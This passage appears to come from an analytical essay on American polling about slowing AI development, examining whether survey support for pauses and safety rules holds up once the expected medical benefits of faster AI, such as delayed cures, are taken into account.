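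The best reply to the sceptic is that sponsors with no stake in a slowdown, or with the opposite interest, have found the same preference for caution. Verasight, for example, paid for its own poll. In a Gallup survey with SCSP, which wants the United States to stay ahead in AI, 80 percent of respondents favoured keeping safety rules. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that asked voters to choose between a careful approach that manages potential risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. About 8 in 10 chose the careful approach, even though the question included a reason to move fast. The Center for Data Innovation's 2024 result on China is one of the few exceptions.

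This reply supports the claim that more Americans want AI to go slower than want it to go faster. It does not establish any particular percentage, and it does not apply to a halt, which was far less popular than guardrails in the one poll that compared them directly. Nor does it show that people who support slowing down expect it to work. Public First (2025) found that Americans in both parties were torn over whether it was possible to slow AI development. The pause questions from YouGov and Verasight are worded as if it is, so their majorities may include many people who like the idea of a pause but doubt that one is possible.

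## Expected medical benefits and support for slowing down

None of the questions described so far mentioned that slower AI might delay cures. Harris came closest when it asked people to accept a delay to "breakthroughs", as Axios reported, but it didn't mention medicine. If Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, even a short delay could cost many lives, and people might answer differently if pollsters told them this.

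### What Americans expect from AI in medicine

Americans have been more hopeful about AI in medicine than in other parts of life. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a telephone survey of 1,562 adults in April 2025. Fifty-nine percent thought AI would do more good than harm in medical advances, and 24 percent thought the opposite. More people expected harm (44 percent) than good (38 percent) in their own day-to-day lives, and respondents were even more pessimistic about education.

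A year later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 43 percent expected AI to do more good than harm in health care, while 45 percent expected more harm than good. But this time Quinnipiac had asked about "health care", which covers insurers and hospital paperwork as well as new drugs, and in the 2025 survey 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI screening health insurance claims. Opinion of AI had worsened in general, but on the two questions that Quinnipiac repeated word for word, the share expecting more good fell by only four or five points. The 16-point gap between the two years on medicine is therefore probably due more to the new wording than to a change in opinion.

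Expecting some good from AI is also very different from expecting cures. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,122 adult citizens how AI would compare with professionals at various tasks in ten years. For diagnosing medical conditions, 32 percent thought AI would be better, 23 percent about equal and 32 percent worse. For scientific research, 34 percent thought it would be better and 27 percent worse. These expectations are modest compared with Amodei's. Respondents who don't expect AI to cure anything will not see a delayed cure as a loss from slowing it down.

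People are even warier of AI in their own care. Public First's May 2024 survey report, *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues), found that 37 percent supported using AI to diagnose patients, rising to 70 percent if a human doctor double-checked the result. In 2026, Quinnipiac University asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. 81 percent still wanted both the AI and a human, while 14 percent wanted only the human and 3 percent wanted only the AI. This distrust is weak evidence of how people feel about AI's role in finding cures, since a patient who would never let AI read her scan may still welcome a drug it helped to discover.

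People can also believe that AI companies are aiming for medical progress without expecting it to happen. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults for what purposes AI companies were trying to encourage the use of AI. Seventy-one percent said scientific and medical advancements, and 78 percent said giving themselves more power. At least 49 percent must have said both, which means that many Americans attribute both good and selfish aims to the companies.

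### Why two majorities do not measure a trade-off

YouGov found in 2023 that 69 percent of Americans backed a pause, and Quinnipiac found in 2025 that 59 percent expected medical gains. Together, these results do not show that the public would accept later cures for the sake of safety. They would not show this even if one pollster had asked the same people both questions.

If 69 percent backed the pause and 59 percent expected medical gains, then between 28 and 59 percent held both views. The minimum is 28 percent because, even if all of the 31 percent who did not back the pause expected medical gains, the other 28 percent who expected them must have backed it. The maximum is 59 percent, which would mean that everyone who expected medical gains also backed the pause. In general, if a and b are the two percentages, the overlap is at least a + b − 100 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most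 the smaller of the two. With the 64 percent that the Future of Life Institute reported for a pause in 2025, the range is 23 to 59 percent.

Knowing exactly how many people both expect medical benefits from AI and support a pause would not show whether they would accept slower medical progress for safety, because neither question asked them to choose. Some may assume that a pause would last six months and that patients can wait that long. Others may think that it would stop work on chatbots but not drug research, or may never have connected the two subjects. People who back a pause and expect nothing from medical AI do not think they are giving up any cures.

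### Do people who expect more from AI want it to slow down less?

Rethink Priorities asked about both a pause and AI's overall effects in a 2023 survey. It estimated that 48 percent of adults expected AI to do more good than harm, 31 percent expected more harm than good, and 51 percent supported a pause. It also found that those who expected more good were especially likely to oppose a pause. The share of adults who both expected more good and supported a pause was therefore probably lower than about 24 percent, which is what it would have been if the two answers were unrelated (48 percent of 51 percent).

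This fits the idea that people resist a slowdown when they think they have something to lose by it. But it is only a correlation, and "more good than harm" reflects expected risks as well as benefits. Someone who expects few benefits and no dangers would give the same answer as someone who expects great benefits and moderate dangers. The first person would oppose a pause because it seems pointless, not because it might delay cures. The measure is also unstable. A few months earlier, Monmouth University asked a similar question with fewer answer choices and a description of AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9 percent expected more good than harm.

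Comparing age groups suggests the opposite pattern. Older people have the most to gain from new treatments soon, and they are somewhat more hopeful about medical AI. In the YouGov survey, 37 percent of those aged 65 and over thought AI would be better than professionals at diagnosis in a decade, against 26 percent of those under 30. In the CBS News poll, 79 percent of the older group and 65 percent of the younger one said companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances. Yet older people are the most likely to say that AI is moving too fast, and in the Rethink Priorities survey they were the most supportive of a pause. Hope for medical progress evidently doesn't stop a group from being cautious. However, age groups differ in many other ways, and within each group the more hopeful people may still be less cautious.

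Some people object to AI regardless of its benefits. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for the University of Wisconsin–Madison. About 27 percent agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of the potential benefits, while 50 percent disagreed. Thirty-six percent agreed that the potential benefits would make it irresponsible *not* to create AI, and 34 percent disagreed. Before answering, respondents read that AI can help with medical research, along with uses such as self-driving cars and music recommendations. The statements were about whether to create AI at all, not how fast, but the results suggest that a promise of cures would not sway perhaps a quarter of the public, and that a somewhat larger group already thinks the benefits create a duty to go ahead.

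A choice between slowing down and speeding up measures the trade-off more closely when it names the benefits of speed. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024) reports a January 2024 question that gave respondents the argument that faster development would make "our lives better and our economies richer", and the argument that AI poses safety risks. Forty-seven percent leaned towards slowing down, 24 percent leaned towards speeding up, and 29 percent took neither side. Among those who took a side, 66 percent wanted to slow down, well below the 86 percent in the 2023 AIPI question, which asked only whether to slow down or go faster. The stated benefits may explain some of the difference, but so may the different samples and answer scales. The benefits in Verasight's question are also less specific than a medical benefit such as a cure for a parent's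 cancer.

### A survey that described the benefits first

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation measures informed opinion by having people read a briefing and arguments from both sides before they give their views. Its *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) polled 3,610 registered voters in February 2024. The briefing told them that AI was widely believed to have the potential to create "new life-saving drugs", detect tumours earlier than doctors can and reduce road deaths. It then described dangers, from biased decisions to programs that humans could no longer control.

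One proposal would require AI programs to pass tests before anyone could use them for decisions that greatly affect people's lives, such as who gets a loan or which treatments an insurer covers. Respondents read alternating arguments for and against the proposal, five on each side, and rated how convincing each was. One argument against it was that too much caution would hurt innovation and that "we could lose out on many possible benefits of AI". Fifty-one percent found this convincing. A reply that caution was better "even if it means slowing down some innovation" was convincing to 84 percent. After rating the arguments, 80.5 percent favoured the proposal and 19.3 percent opposed it.

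These figures allow a better calculation than the one about the pause, because the same people rated the argument about lost benefits and then voted on the policy. At least 32 percent of respondents (51.4 + 80.5 − 100) found the argument convincing and favoured testing anyway. When the university repeated the exercise with 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025, 60 percent found the argument convincing and 79 percent favoured testing, so at least 39 percent did both, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The other four opposing arguments had also become more convincing, so the rise from 51.4 to 60 percent doesn't show that Americans had come to care more about the benefits in particular.

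This is the best available evidence that people can take the downsides of caution seriously and still choose caution. It is limited as evidence about cures, because the tests would apply to software that makes decisions about people, and few respondents would have seen why checking a bank's loan program should delay a cancer drug. The arguments for testing were also more vivid. Supporters could point to people whom a faulty fraud-detection program had wrongly accused, some of whom lost their homes, and to hundreds of thousands of patients wrongly refused treatment. Opponents could point only to "many possible benefits", not to a patient who would die waiting for a drug.

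The same survey asked some respondents about an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI, which is closer to what Amodei and others want to slow down. Seventy-seven percent of them were in favour. The opposing argument in this question was about national sovereignty and the power of a global inspection agency, and did not mention lost benefits.

### No poll seems to name a delay, a disease or a number of lives

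No pollster appears to have asked Americans whether they would accept slower AI if it meant waiting a stated number of years for a treatment, leaving a named disease uncured for longer or losing a given number of lives. When pollsters do mention a downside to slowing down, it usually involves China. Public First's *What does the public think about AI?* (2025), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, reports that Americans were torn over whether slowing AI would be worth doing if it let China take the lead. Its slides also list faster science among the biggest benefits that people saw in AI, but Public First did not ask people to weigh that benefit against slowing down.

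Public First also ran a 2024 poll for the Center for Data Innovation that asked people to choose between staying at the technological frontier and risking a Chinese lead, and to explain their choice. Dupont and colleagues print 16 of the explanations given by people who chose the frontier. Only one, from a Republican woman aged 65 or over, mentions saving lives. Most are about rivals or American power. These explanations may not be typical, and the question had just prompted people to think about China, but they don't suggest that medical progress was a common reason for wanting to go fast.

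Support for slowing down would plausibly fall if a pollster mentioned patients who would have to wait for treatment. Mentioning a drawback of slowing down has changed answers before. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked the same people twice whether they wanted policies to develop AI as quickly as possible. After they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, 33 percent said yes, an increase of 14 percent (presumably percentage points, from 19). Concern for a dying relative may well sway people more than concern about a foreign rival.

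The other possibility is that people already take such benefits for granted and choose caution regardless. The Maryland results support this, as does long experience with medicines. Drug trials delay treatments, yet the Future of Life Institute found that nearly three-quarters of adults wanted AI regulated "like pharmaceuticals", with extensive testing before release. A sceptic could answer that the public accepts drug trials partly because it rarely sees the harm from delay. Hardly anyone can identify the patients who died because a good drug came late, whereas the victims of an unsafe drug are easier to identify and may sue.

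Both accounts may be right, for different policies. If mentioning delayed medical benefits lowered support by 14 points, as mentioning the threat of China did, support for keeping safety rules would fall from 80 percent in Gallup's poll to about 66 percent, still a large majority. Support for a pause would fall from 51 percent in Rethink Priorities' poll to 37 percent. These figures are guesses, because the 14-point drop comes from a different question. But a pause would also delay research more than most safety rules would, which gives its supporters more reason to reconsider.

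A pollster could test this by telling a random half of a sample that a two-year slowdown might delay new cancer treatments by two years. The question would need to give an equally concrete reason for slowing down, because comparing a named disease with unspecified "risks" would bias answers against a slowdown. Some respondents would still reject the premise, because many Americans doubt that AI will outperform a doctor, let alone cure cancer.
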